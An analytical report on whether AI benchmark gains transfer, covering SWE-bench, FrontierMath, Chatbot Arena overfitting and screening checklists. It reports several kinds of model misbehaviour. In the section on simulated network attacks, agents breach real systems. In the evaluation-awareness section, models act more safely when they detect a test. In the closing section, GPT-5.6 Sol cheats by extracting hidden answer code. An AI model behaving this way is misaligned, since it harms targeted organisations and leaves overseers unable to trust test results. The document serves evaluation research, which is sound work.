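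The tasks are also easier than a programmer's usual work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. The descriptions are clear and the solutions unambiguous, largely because the screening removed unclear and ambiguous tasks. Anyone interested in performance on large, vaguely specified projects would need other evidence.

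#### Verdict on SWE-bench Verified

The criteria flag the benchmark for contamination. Its solutions were already on public websites, and the developers kept no tasks unpublished and warned of the problem in their announcement. The benchmark fails two of Bean and colleagues' items, on holding tasks back and on investigating prior exposure. BetterBench's criterion on web scraping is also relevant.

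The checklists would have missed the strict tests. Bean and colleagues ask developers to verify the quality of every item, and the benchmark would have met that criterion because three reviewers had read each one. A screener who checked 30 random tasks might have missed the problem too. The sample would have contained about five of the 82 flawed tasks, but someone who recognises one flaw in four has a 28% chance of finding none. Finding just one would hardly have justified rejecting the benchmark.

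The criteria would probably have missed the maintainers' objections too. The checklist calls for a link to real applications, and it is hard to think of a better one than real bugs in real software. But the maintainers' standard for success differed from the benchmark's, and neither checklist covers whether the people who will use the output would accept it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist would have prompted some questions about the tests' coverage, but poorly styled code can pass even thorough tests.

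### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are meant to be longer and more realistic, and they come from the history of public and private code repositories. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete solution word for word. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

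OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). Engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks in parallel, with five engineers per task, and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the other 445 tasks in depth, so both counts could be too low.

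Some tasks had problems also found in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required unstated details and descriptions that omitted requirements. Others had descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, or tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass. The engineers named incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Incomplete tests explain at most about 30 of those passes on the agents' count and 69 on the engineers'. For the rest, the model must have met requirements that the task description omitted or got wrong. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or seen the solution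 in training. OpenAI does not say which, but a score above the share of sound tasks is a good reason to investigate how the model passed the broken ones.

The audit does not show that the gain failed to transfer. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% represents 417 more passes, far more than the number of broken tasks on either count, so much of it must have come from sound tasks. Nobody has yet compared these scores with maintainers' decisions, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified.

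The criteria narrowly flag SWE-bench Pro, through Bean and colleagues' item about verifying every task. The public tasks were available to inspect when OpenAI recommended them. A random sample of thirty would have contained about nine broken tasks, so even a screener who recognised only one in four of those would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one. But the screener would have needed to be able to read unfamiliar code and tests, and not simply take the developers' word that someone had checked the tasks. OpenAI had just spent months learning how this kind of benchmark goes wrong, yet it checked the replacement for contamination before recommending it and audited the tasks only afterwards.

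### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, from advanced coursework to research level, with answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, which runs it, claims it measures advanced mathematical ability. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

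That is a higher error rate than in either coding benchmark, but wrong answers alone need not change which model ranks higher. Suppose that a fifth of a benchmark's answers are wrong and that models never match a wrong answer by luck. A model that can solve half the problems will score 40%, and one that can solve 80% will score 64%. The errors cap scores at 80% and shrink a real gain of 30 points to 24, but the better model still scores higher. Similarly, when OpenAI screened SWE-bench, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%, and OpenAI attributed most of the increase to removing tasks that were impossible to solve.

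GSM8K's questions and answers are mostly sound, but some models' gains on it were partly specific to those questions, a problem that correcting every mistake in the benchmark would not have fixed. A screener therefore needs to check separately whether a benchmark's answers are right and whether a higher score reflects better performance outside the benchmark.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised problems in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed. The later score suggests that few errors remain, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong reference answer unless it has seen it. It doesn't show how much the model would help a mathematician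 choose a question or write a proof.

No one has demonstrated a failure to transfer, so a checklist would have had nothing to flag there. The verdict that best fits the errors is "missed". Epoch has kept most of the problems unpublished to guard against contamination, so a screener could not have checked the answers without a confidential review by mathematicians with the right specialities.

### Simulated network attacks

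The UK's AI Security Institute measures how dangerous models could be in an attacker's hands by having them try to break into simulated computer networks. Scores rose in 2026. The usual objection to these tests is that simulations are tidier than real networks, so success in a simulation might not carry over to a real attack.

Models then broke into real systems. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

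These events show that models of this generation can break into at least some real systems, not just simulated ones. Dismissing the rising scores because the networks were artificial would therefore have been a mistake.

The breaches don't show that the simulations predict anything precisely. That would require checking whether models with higher scores succeed more often against comparable real targets. No such comparison exists, and failed attempts, unlike breaches, mostly leave no public record. The real systems may have been easier to enter than the simulated ones, and a large group of agents can do things that a single agent cannot. The timing also matches only loosely, since some of the breaches Anthropic disclosed went back to April, when the scores were still rising.

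The breaches also happened during tests of hacking ability, when the models were already looking for ways to break in. They are evidence of what the models can do and how poorly the tests were contained, but much weaker evidence of how often a model would attack a real system during ordinary work.

None of the three verdicts applies here, because the benchmark has not failed. Of these cases, it comes closest to showing a gain that also appeared outside the test. A screener could fairly have marked down the tasks for using artificial networks, but that would have been a poor reason to ignore the scores.

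## How well the criteria separate failed from sound benchmarks

The 27-item checklist from Bean and colleagues did better than BetterBench on ten past cases, flagging six of them while BetterBench flagged two. The table's last column covers two statistical tests: the capabilities correlation and trivial solvers, such as one that picks an answer without seeing the question. "Missed" in that column means neither test would have given a warning related to the cause of the problem.

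| Case | Main cause of doubt | BetterBench | 27-item checklist | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, all options shown | comparing the options gives away answers | Other reason | Flagged | Flagged |
| StereoSet | faulty sentence pairs | Other reason | Flagged | Unknown |
| CrowS-Pairs | faulty sentence pairs | Other reason | Flagged | Flagged |
| BBQ accuracy | people read it as fairness in general | Other reason | Other reason | Flagged |
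| Fixed sets of attacks | nobody fitted the attacks to the defence | Other reason | Other reason | Missed |
| WMDP after knowledge removal | a wrong answer may hide knowledge | Other reason | Other reason | Missed |
| GSM8K | training on the questions or similar ones | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| SWE-bench Verified | leaked solutions | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| SWE-bench Pro | broken tasks | Other reason | Flagged | Missed |
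| FrontierMath | errors in the problems | Does not apply | Missed | Missed |
| **Flagged** | | **2 of 9** | **6 of 10** | **3 of 9** |

*"Other reason" is short for "flagged for another reason".*

Almost no benchmark meets all of BetterBench's criteria, so its entry is "other reason" wherever none of them bears on the cause. BetterBench does not apply to FrontierMath because Reuel and colleagues designed it for public benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs fails the trivial-solver test because a model that chooses at random gets 50%, the ideal score. On StereoSet the same model gets only 50 points out of 100, so the test does not flag it. The correlations that flag BBQ date from 2024 or later, so they would have helped only people who adopted it after that. SWE-bench Verified counts as flagged because of its leaked solutions, although the checklists would have missed its overly strict tests.

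Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, six flags out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The sample is not random, because all ten were well known enough for someone to investigate, and some are closely related, such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

The evidence of failure also varies in strength. For the fixed attack sets and WMDP, researchers repeated the measurement under harder conditions, and much of the reported gain disappeared. For most of the others, they found a fault in the benchmark but did not show that gains failed to transfer. Neither checklist flagged the attack sets or WMDP, so the checklists did worst on the clearest failures.

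The table can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because it contains no benchmark whose gains are known to have transferred. GSM8K comes closest. It has no reserve of unpublished questions, which was a useful warning about some smaller models but a false alarm for the leading models of 2024, whose scores held up on new questions.

### What a warning is worth

The true share of benchmarks that fail to transfer is unknown, but suppose it is 30%. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of the papers they reviewed, so a criterion requiring them would flag about 84 of every 100 benchmarks. Even if those 84 include all 30 failures, the other 54 are false alarms. A flagged benchmark therefore has at most a 36% chance (30/84) of failing, compared with 30% for benchmarks overall.

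A criterion that flags fewer benchmarks can be more informative. Bean and colleagues found no evidence of validity in 46.6% of papers. If 30% of benchmarks fail and this criterion flags all of them, a flagged benchmark has a 64% chance of failing (30/46.6).

Both figures are ceilings, because they assume that the criterion flags every failed benchmark. In general,

P(failure given a flag) = P(flag given failure) × P(failure) / P(flag)

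and the ceilings set the first term on the right to 1. The table shows what happens when the criterion catches fewer failures.

| Share of failed benchmarks flagged | No statistical tests | No evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 64% |
| 84% | 30% | 54% |
| 60% | 21% | 39% |
| 46.6% | 17% | 30% |

*Chance that a flagged benchmark fails, if 30% of all benchmarks fail.*

A result of 30% means the flag is uninformative, because failed benchmarks get it exactly as often as the rest. Below 30%, the flag would count in a benchmark's favour. Neither checklist's developers report data showing which row is closest to the truth.

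The criteria separate failed from sound benchmarks even less well if any single weakness counts as a warning. Bean and colleagues write that nearly every paper they reviewed had a weakness in at least one area, so almost every benchmark would get a warning, and the chance that a flagged benchmark has failed would stay at about 30%.

Flags that are rarer than failures will miss some of them. Only 21.8% of the papers did not define the phenomenon, so a missing definition could at best identify 73% of the failures (21.8 out of 30). A missing definition could still be a strong warning, but the reviewers barely agreed on which papers had a definition.

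### Which cases are a fair test

The checklists' developers already knew about the famous benchmark failures, so a fair test requires a benchmark that was released after the checklist and whose flaw was discovered even later.

BetterBench dates from 2024 and Bean and colleagues' checklist from 2025. That rules out most of the ten cases, including TruthfulQA, the bias benchmarks, GSM8K and WMDP. SWE-bench Verified also came out in 2024, and its developers had already warned about the leaked solutions.

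Two cases remain, SWE-bench Pro and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, both from 2025. Both are valid tests of BetterBench, which gave no relevant warning about SWE-bench Pro and does not cover FrontierMath. They are borderline tests of Bean and colleagues' checklist because it also appeared in 2025, though the faults in both benchmarks became public only in 2026. The checklist narrowly flagged SWE-bench Pro but missed the errors in FrontierMath, which is very little evidence in its favor.

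The criteria come only partly from famous failures. To draft the recommendations in Bean and colleagues' review, Bean read 50 of the papers and went through the reviewers' notes on all 445, and several authors then revised the draft over five meetings. Most of those 445 benchmarks were not known failures, so testing the criteria on famous failures is less circular. But a list of what papers commonly leave out will contain many items that most papers fail, and those items are the most limited in how well they can separate failed benchmarks from sound ones.

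Hindsight also affects the verdicts, because whoever assigns them already knows what went wrong. A better procedure would give assessors a mix of failed and sound benchmarks, with only the material available at release, and ask them to score each one without knowing its history.

#### What a prospective study would need

Neither paper tests whether benchmarks that score well on its checklist transfer better. Reuel and colleagues validated BetterBench with user comments and self-assessment, which can make a checklist clearer but don't measure how well it predicts transfer.

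A direct test would score new benchmarks on the day of release, wait for model developers to raise the scores, and then measure transfer with fresh items or real outcomes. Suppose that 20% of the high-scoring benchmarks fail and 40% of the low-scoring ones do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group would need about

7.85 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 79 benchmarks

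The study would need nearly 160 benchmarks in all, with a measurement of transfer for each. Most of the work would be measuring transfer, because at most 31.2% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared results with a more realistic setting.

### What happened to quality scores in medicine

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with clinical trials. Reviewers who pooled the results of many trials in a systematic review used to rate each trial by adding up points for good practice. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues tested 25 of these rating scales on the same 17 trials, which compared low-molecular-weight heparin with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery.

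The choice of scale could reverse the conclusion. Low-molecular-weight heparin looked better only in the low-quality trials with six of the scales, and only in the high-quality trials with seven others. The remaining 12 scales gave similar results for both groups. The summed scores were not significantly related to the size of the benefit the trials reported.

One individual feature, whether the people judging the outcome knew which drug a patient had received, did matter. Trials in which they knew exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%. A summed score can hide a problem like this by adding points for unrelated strengths. *Quality of studies included* notes that many scores give points for calculating the required sample size, which affects a trial's precision rather than its validity. *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base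 for ECT in depression* objects to a scale that gave patients' own ratings the same weight as random assignment to treatment.

Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, complained that the 1999 study used an old version of their checklist, which they had since changed. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge their current work, but it doesn't explain why scales that were all supposed to measure quality disagreed so badly about the same 17 trials.

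#### Judging each source of bias separately

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, had been wary of complex scores from the start. In its 1994 guidance, it warned that they risk "confusing the quality of reporting with the quality of the trial" (quoted in Pacheco and Riera, 2025, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*). Many Cochrane review groups used numerical scores anyway, according to *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias*.

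Cochrane introduced a different tool in 2008. Reviewers rate each source of bias as low, high or unclear risk, and support each rating with a description of what the trial did. Under the 2011 version, a high risk in one key area is enough to make the trial's overall risk high.

This solved the averaging problem but did not show how to predict which trials are biased. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) examined 24 individual quality measures in 276 trials. None was significantly associated with treatment effects across the whole sample. Some were within particular areas of medicine, but not always in the same direction.

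A larger analysis of 1,973 trials, *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012), did find that trials without clear double-blinding exaggerated effects by 13% on average. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor researchers know who got which treatment. The bias came mainly from trials with subjective outcomes, with little sign of it when the outcome was death or another objective measure.

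Reviewers also disagreed when rating each source of bias separately. Pacheco and Riera report poor agreement between reviewers with both the 2008 tool and the more detailed one that Cochrane replaced it with in 2019. At a workshop they attended, the audience still could not agree on how to rate the first source of bias after two hours of discussion. A different group released a simpler tool in 2025.

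The medical results are a good reason to distrust averages such as BetterBench's design score, although benchmarks differ from clinical trials in important ways and no pool of hundreds of comparable benchmarks exists in which to look for the same effects. GPQA's BetterBench score was twice MMLU's, yet the two were almost level on BenchRisk, so the choice of scale changes conclusions about benchmarks too. The results on blinding also suggest that a criterion may matter for some kinds of benchmark and hardly at all for others. For instance, an unvalidated grader is probably a bigger worry when a language model judges essays than when a program compares numbers.

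Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators either require a minimum BetterBench score or accept only benchmarks that meet certain criteria. The medical evidence supports the second option, if regulators choose the criteria carefully.

### A rule for deciding on adoption

Whether a warning sign justifies rejecting a benchmark depends on the relative harm of adopting a failed benchmark and rejecting a sound one. If adopting a failed one is twice as harmful, rejection makes sense when the chance of failure is above one in three. At the illustrative 30% failure rate, missing statistical tests would justify rejection only if at least 93% of failed benchmarks lacked them. Missing evidence of validity would justify it if at least 52% of failed benchmarks lacked that evidence.

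Since nobody can yet put reliable numbers on most criteria, the choice of conditions has to rest on argument. A criterion should be a condition for adoption if a benchmark that fails it cannot support the user's claim, whatever its other strengths. The user should also be able to check it against the items, the rules or actual results, because developers can always write a reassuring paragraph. Five criteria pass this test, two of them only for certain claims:

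- The tasks match the claim. A test of school mathematics cannot support a claim about reasoning in general.
- The items and grading are sound enough for the differences that the user wants to measure.
- A trivial solver does not get a good score.
- For claims about future models, there are unpublished items or a practical way to write new ones.
- For claims about resistance to misuse or removal of knowledge, the rules require a test by people who adapt their attacks to the defence.

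When a benchmark fails a condition, the user can often still adopt it by narrowing the claim until the benchmark supports it. For example, a fixed set of attacks can show that a defence stops those attacks, and a benchmark whose items are all public can still be used to compare models that finished training before it came out.

Other gaps, such as a lack of error bars, reworded questions, error analysis or comparisons with real use, should only lower confidence in a benchmark. Some are so common that rejecting every benchmark with them would exclude nearly all benchmarks, and users can often fill them in. For example, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical method for estimating uncertainty and the difficulty of individual items, which NIST illustrates with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. Missing badges and metadata should carry almost no weight in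 a decision about validity.

#### What to check first

If the checks are independent, screening takes the least time on average when each check's time is divided by its chance of ending the screening and the checks are run from the lowest result to the highest. Suppose that running trivial solvers takes two hours and rules out 20% of benchmarks, while a capabilities correlation takes 40 hours and rules out 30%. Starting with the solvers takes 2 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 hours on average, and starting with the correlation takes 40 + 0.7 × 2 = 41.4 hours.

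The costs below are rough estimates for one experienced person.

| Step | Check | Cost | If the benchmark fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the claim and compare it with the tasks | under an hour | narrow the claim or stop |
| 2 | Look for unpublished items or a way to write new ones | under an hour | do not use it for future models |
| 3 | For claims about misuse or removed knowledge, look for a required adaptive test | under an hour | claim only that the model withstood these prompts |
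| 4 | Run trivial solvers | a few hours | stop, or remove the affected items |
| 5 | Read 30 random items and check their grading | hours for short questions, days for code | limit the use or wait for a full audit |
| 6 | Calculate the uncertainty | up to a day | ignore differences too small to detect |
| 7 | For safety scores, calculate the capabilities correlation | days, less if scores are available | do not present a gain as separate from general ability |
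| 8 | Compare scores with fresh items or real outcomes | weeks | do not claim transfer |

Steps 1 to 5 are the conditions for adopting a benchmark. Steps 6 and 7 limit what a user can say about a score. Step 8 gives the best evidence, but a user who can't carry it out can still adopt the benchmark provisionally.

This rule has the same weakness as the checklists. Its condition about adaptive testing comes from the attack sets and WMDP, so flagging those two cases would not show that the rule works. Its false-alarm rate is also unknown. Its main advantage over an average is that it ties each failed check to a specific limit on what the user may claim.

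### The rule applied to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is one of the two cases that come closest to a fair test. Suppose that in February 2026 a company considers adopting it to support the claim that models with higher scores fix more real software problems.

The benchmark passes step 1 because its tasks come from real code repositories, though a claim that a model could replace a programmer would fail this step. The benchmark at least partly passes step 2, since some tasks come from private repositories. Step 3 doesn't apply. For step 4, the company would run an agent that changes nothing and see whether it passes any tasks.

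The company would most likely notice a problem at step 5. OpenAI's later estimate implies about nine broken tasks in a sample of 30, so a reader who recognises one in four broken tasks would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least two. Finding exactly two would suggest, at that recognition rate, that the sample contains about eight broken tasks, or 27%.

The company could then wait for a full audit or adopt the benchmark with a limit on the scores it trusts. If 27% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 73%. Scores well below 73% can still separate strong models from weak ones. As scores approach 73%, the company should check how models are passing broken tasks.

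In step 6, the 731 public tasks are enough to detect a difference of about four points, assuming that 15% of the tasks are solved by one model but not the other. A two-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better. Step 7 is unnecessary because the benchmark is supposed to measure capability. Without step 8, the company could say that a model's patches pass the tests, but not that maintainers would accept them.

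The result is provisional adoption for comparing models with middling scores, which would have been a reasonable decision. The best score later reached 80.3%, above the limit, and by then the company would have had a reason to investigate. But the rule depends on the reader finding those two faults. About a third of the time, the same reader would find one or none, and the company might adopt the benchmark without a limit.

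### Guidance from standards bodies

Official guidance covers some of the same steps, but it is voluntary and still developing. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, groups its practices into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Starting with the objective fits the rule above, where the first step is to write down the claim.

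NIST asked for comments by the end of March on how useful and important each practice is, and which are already established. A user must answer the same questions to decide which practices to require and which omissions are minor. Princeton University responded in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings on the reliability of AI agents.

Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves more of the decision to the user. It excludes advice on building evaluations and interpreting their results. It also excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, so it doesn't fill the gap that the attack sets exposed. Tests of agents are outside its scope too, though NAAIMES says many of the practices apply to them.

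Two later NIST projects match particular steps of the rule more closely. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that a draft from August 2026 sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. This could help a user whose claim doesn't match any existing benchmark. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. An outside body that holds the test data can meet the condition about unpublished items without relying on a benchmark's developers. However, the programme will initially cover only models that work with both images and text.

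## Failures that begin after adoption

Screening takes place before most developers have much reason to do well on a benchmark. Adoption gives them that reason, and even if an outside body keeps the test data secret, developers will still respond to the scores it publishes. Later models may also behave in ways that the benchmark's designers never had to consider. Screeners can't find these problems because they don't exist yet, so someone has to check the benchmark again after it is adopted.

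### Optimising for the score

Much of the evidence on this comes from Chatbot Arena, where users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

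In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million contests between models and concluded that developers could overfit the Arena, although users enter new prompts every day, which should make overfitting harder than with a fixed set of questions. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

#### Training on similar tasks

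Companies that connect their own models to the Arena can collect the prompts that users send to those models. The prompts are useful for training because some of them recur. In a sample from December 2024, 7.3% of the prompts appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data in the training mix. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with a language model as judge. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. Scores on MMLU hardly changed (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%), so Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains did not generalise.

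LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a gain on ArenaHard is not a gain on the Arena, where people judge the responses. The objection is fair. ArenaHard ranks existing models in almost the same order as the Arena, but that agreement may not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The MMLU result is also weak evidence, because nobody would expect training on conversations to help much with multiple-choice questions about school subjects. Prompts from users of another chat service would have been a better test of transfer.

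#### Choosing among model versions

Developers can also raise a score without any Arena data, by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on the Arena shortly before it launched Llama 4.

The winning version's score has probably been raised by luck, even if voters do like that version most. If several equally good versions each get a score with standard error s, the highest score will on average be too high by about 0.56s with two versions, 1.5s with ten and 2.0s with 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±21 points. An interval that wide implies that s is about 11 points, so the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 22 points from luck, enough to raise its expected win rate from 50% to 53%.

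LMArena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. More votes do make s smaller, so LMArena is right about the part of the gain that comes from luck. It also rejects a simulation by Singh and colleagues that found a gain of about 100 points, because they chose the spread of the scores themselves. Their paper also reports this simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

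LMArena has promised that if a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until that model has received 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but they won't show whether the chosen version is better for people who don't use Arena. Arena users are not typical. For example, in a published set of 33,000 Arena prompts, dozens mention Star Trek and none mention Chaucer.

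#### Reporting only the best result

Selective reporting withholds information from readers, even if it doesn't change the model. If a company tests 27 versions and readers see only one score, they can't tell whether that score is typical or the best of many. LMArena responded to this criticism by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison answered that this misses the main point, because the other scores stay hidden.

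Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Both rules would be easy to apply on a site that runs all the tests itself, but nobody outside a company can count how many times it runs a downloadable benchmark.

#### Fresh items and what they cost

After a benchmark is adopted, evaluators can check whether developers have trained on its items or used them to choose a model version by comparing scores on the benchmark with scores on new, equally difficult items, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8K. The comparison works only if developers have had no chance to use the new items in either way. A lower score on the new items doesn't show which practice was responsible, and the comparison can't recover scores that a company never published.

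Writing the items is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, a tester needs roughly

7.85 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,000 items

in each of the two sets. At half an hour to write and check each item, the new set would take 500 hours. A reserve of unpublished items avoids this later work, but it wears out with use. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries of the same held-out set among the ways that test information can reach a model. Every score that a developer gets back reveals a little about the hidden items, so it makes sense to save the reserve for occasional audits.

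### Evaluation awareness

A safety test can have realistic tasks, a correct grader and secret items, and still lose its meaning if models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a model behaves safely at rate g when it thinks someone is testing it and at rate b otherwise. If it recognises a share a of the test items and mistakes a share f of real requests for tests, then

test score = a × g + (1 − a) × b

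safe behaviour in use = f × g + (1 − f) × b

Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it suspects it is being tested (g) and 90% of the time when it doesn't (b). If it suspects a test in 20% of real use (f), it behaves safely in 91.8% of real use. The test gives the same figure if the model also recognises 20% of the test items (a). If a later version recognises 80% of them, its score rises to 97.2% although its behaviour in real use is the same. The error is (a − f) × (g − b), which is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in testing and in real use, or if it behaves equally safely whether or not it suspects one.

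#### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Scores are given as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

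Asking models whether they are being tested measures what they can recognise when prompted, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. To measure that, developers often count how many transcripts contain a remark about being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Training aimed only at improving a model's abilities may be enough to make it reason more about grading and oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found this increase in o3 and later OpenAI models as such training continued. It appeared in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

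A count of remarks can miss a lot. The system cards that developers publish with new models give several examples from 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, as Anthropic's card explains in a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- For Claude Opus 4.8, two measures disagreed. It mentioned testing more often than other recent models, but data from the auditing tool Petri pointed the other way, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on its card.
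- Anthropic found significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put it into words.
- Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, Anthropic reported.

Fewer remarks from a model about being tested therefore don't prove that the test has become more convincing. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also look there for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it covers. Outsiders rarely have this access to commercial models.

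#### Whether it changes what models do

The effect on behaviour is harder to establish. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, but with only 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer.

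Nayan and colleagues conclude that test results are an upper limit on how safely models behave in use. But compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. This fits their conclusion poorly, because models that behaved well only for graders would be expected to comply more often. However, a statement in a prompt may not affect a model in the same way as its own inference about whether it is being tested.

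They also found that some apparent awareness of being tested was only a response to formatting. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 when the format of a prompt no longer revealed its purpose. This distinction matters less for validity than it may seem, because a model that becomes more cautious whenever it sees a tidy multiple-choice question will get a misleading safety score even if it doesn't recognize the question as a test.

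#### Comparing tests with real use

Observing a model in deployment gives direct evidence of how it behaves in use, which a test score can only estimate. It can also show what makes a test recognisable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a model suspects a test because a request is unusually dangerous, it would probably suspect the same thing if a real user made that request, so the result may still be representative. If the clue is a fake file system or an odd tool, the testers should fix the environment, because real users' requests won't contain that clue.

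A fair comparison of test and real-use transcripts needs similar tasks in both sets, and preferably the same model. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Using the same model is difficult before release, when a new model has little or no history of real use.

Developers can begin by monitoring how their own staff use a model. Anthropic lists automated monitoring of internal use as evidence in a system card, and OpenAI found incidents through similar monitoring and shared them with METR. The main difficulties are getting access to private logs and collecting enough sessions. A reviewer needs about 30,000 sessions without a single case to be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs no more than once in 10,000 sessions, and even this assumes that the monitor recognises the behaviour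 when it occurs.

### When models outgrow the scoring rules

A scoring rule may work well until a model does something the rule doesn't cover. METR (2026) ran into this when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

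| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

*METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.*

The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Suppose a model attempts five long tasks, solves one honestly, cheats on two and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

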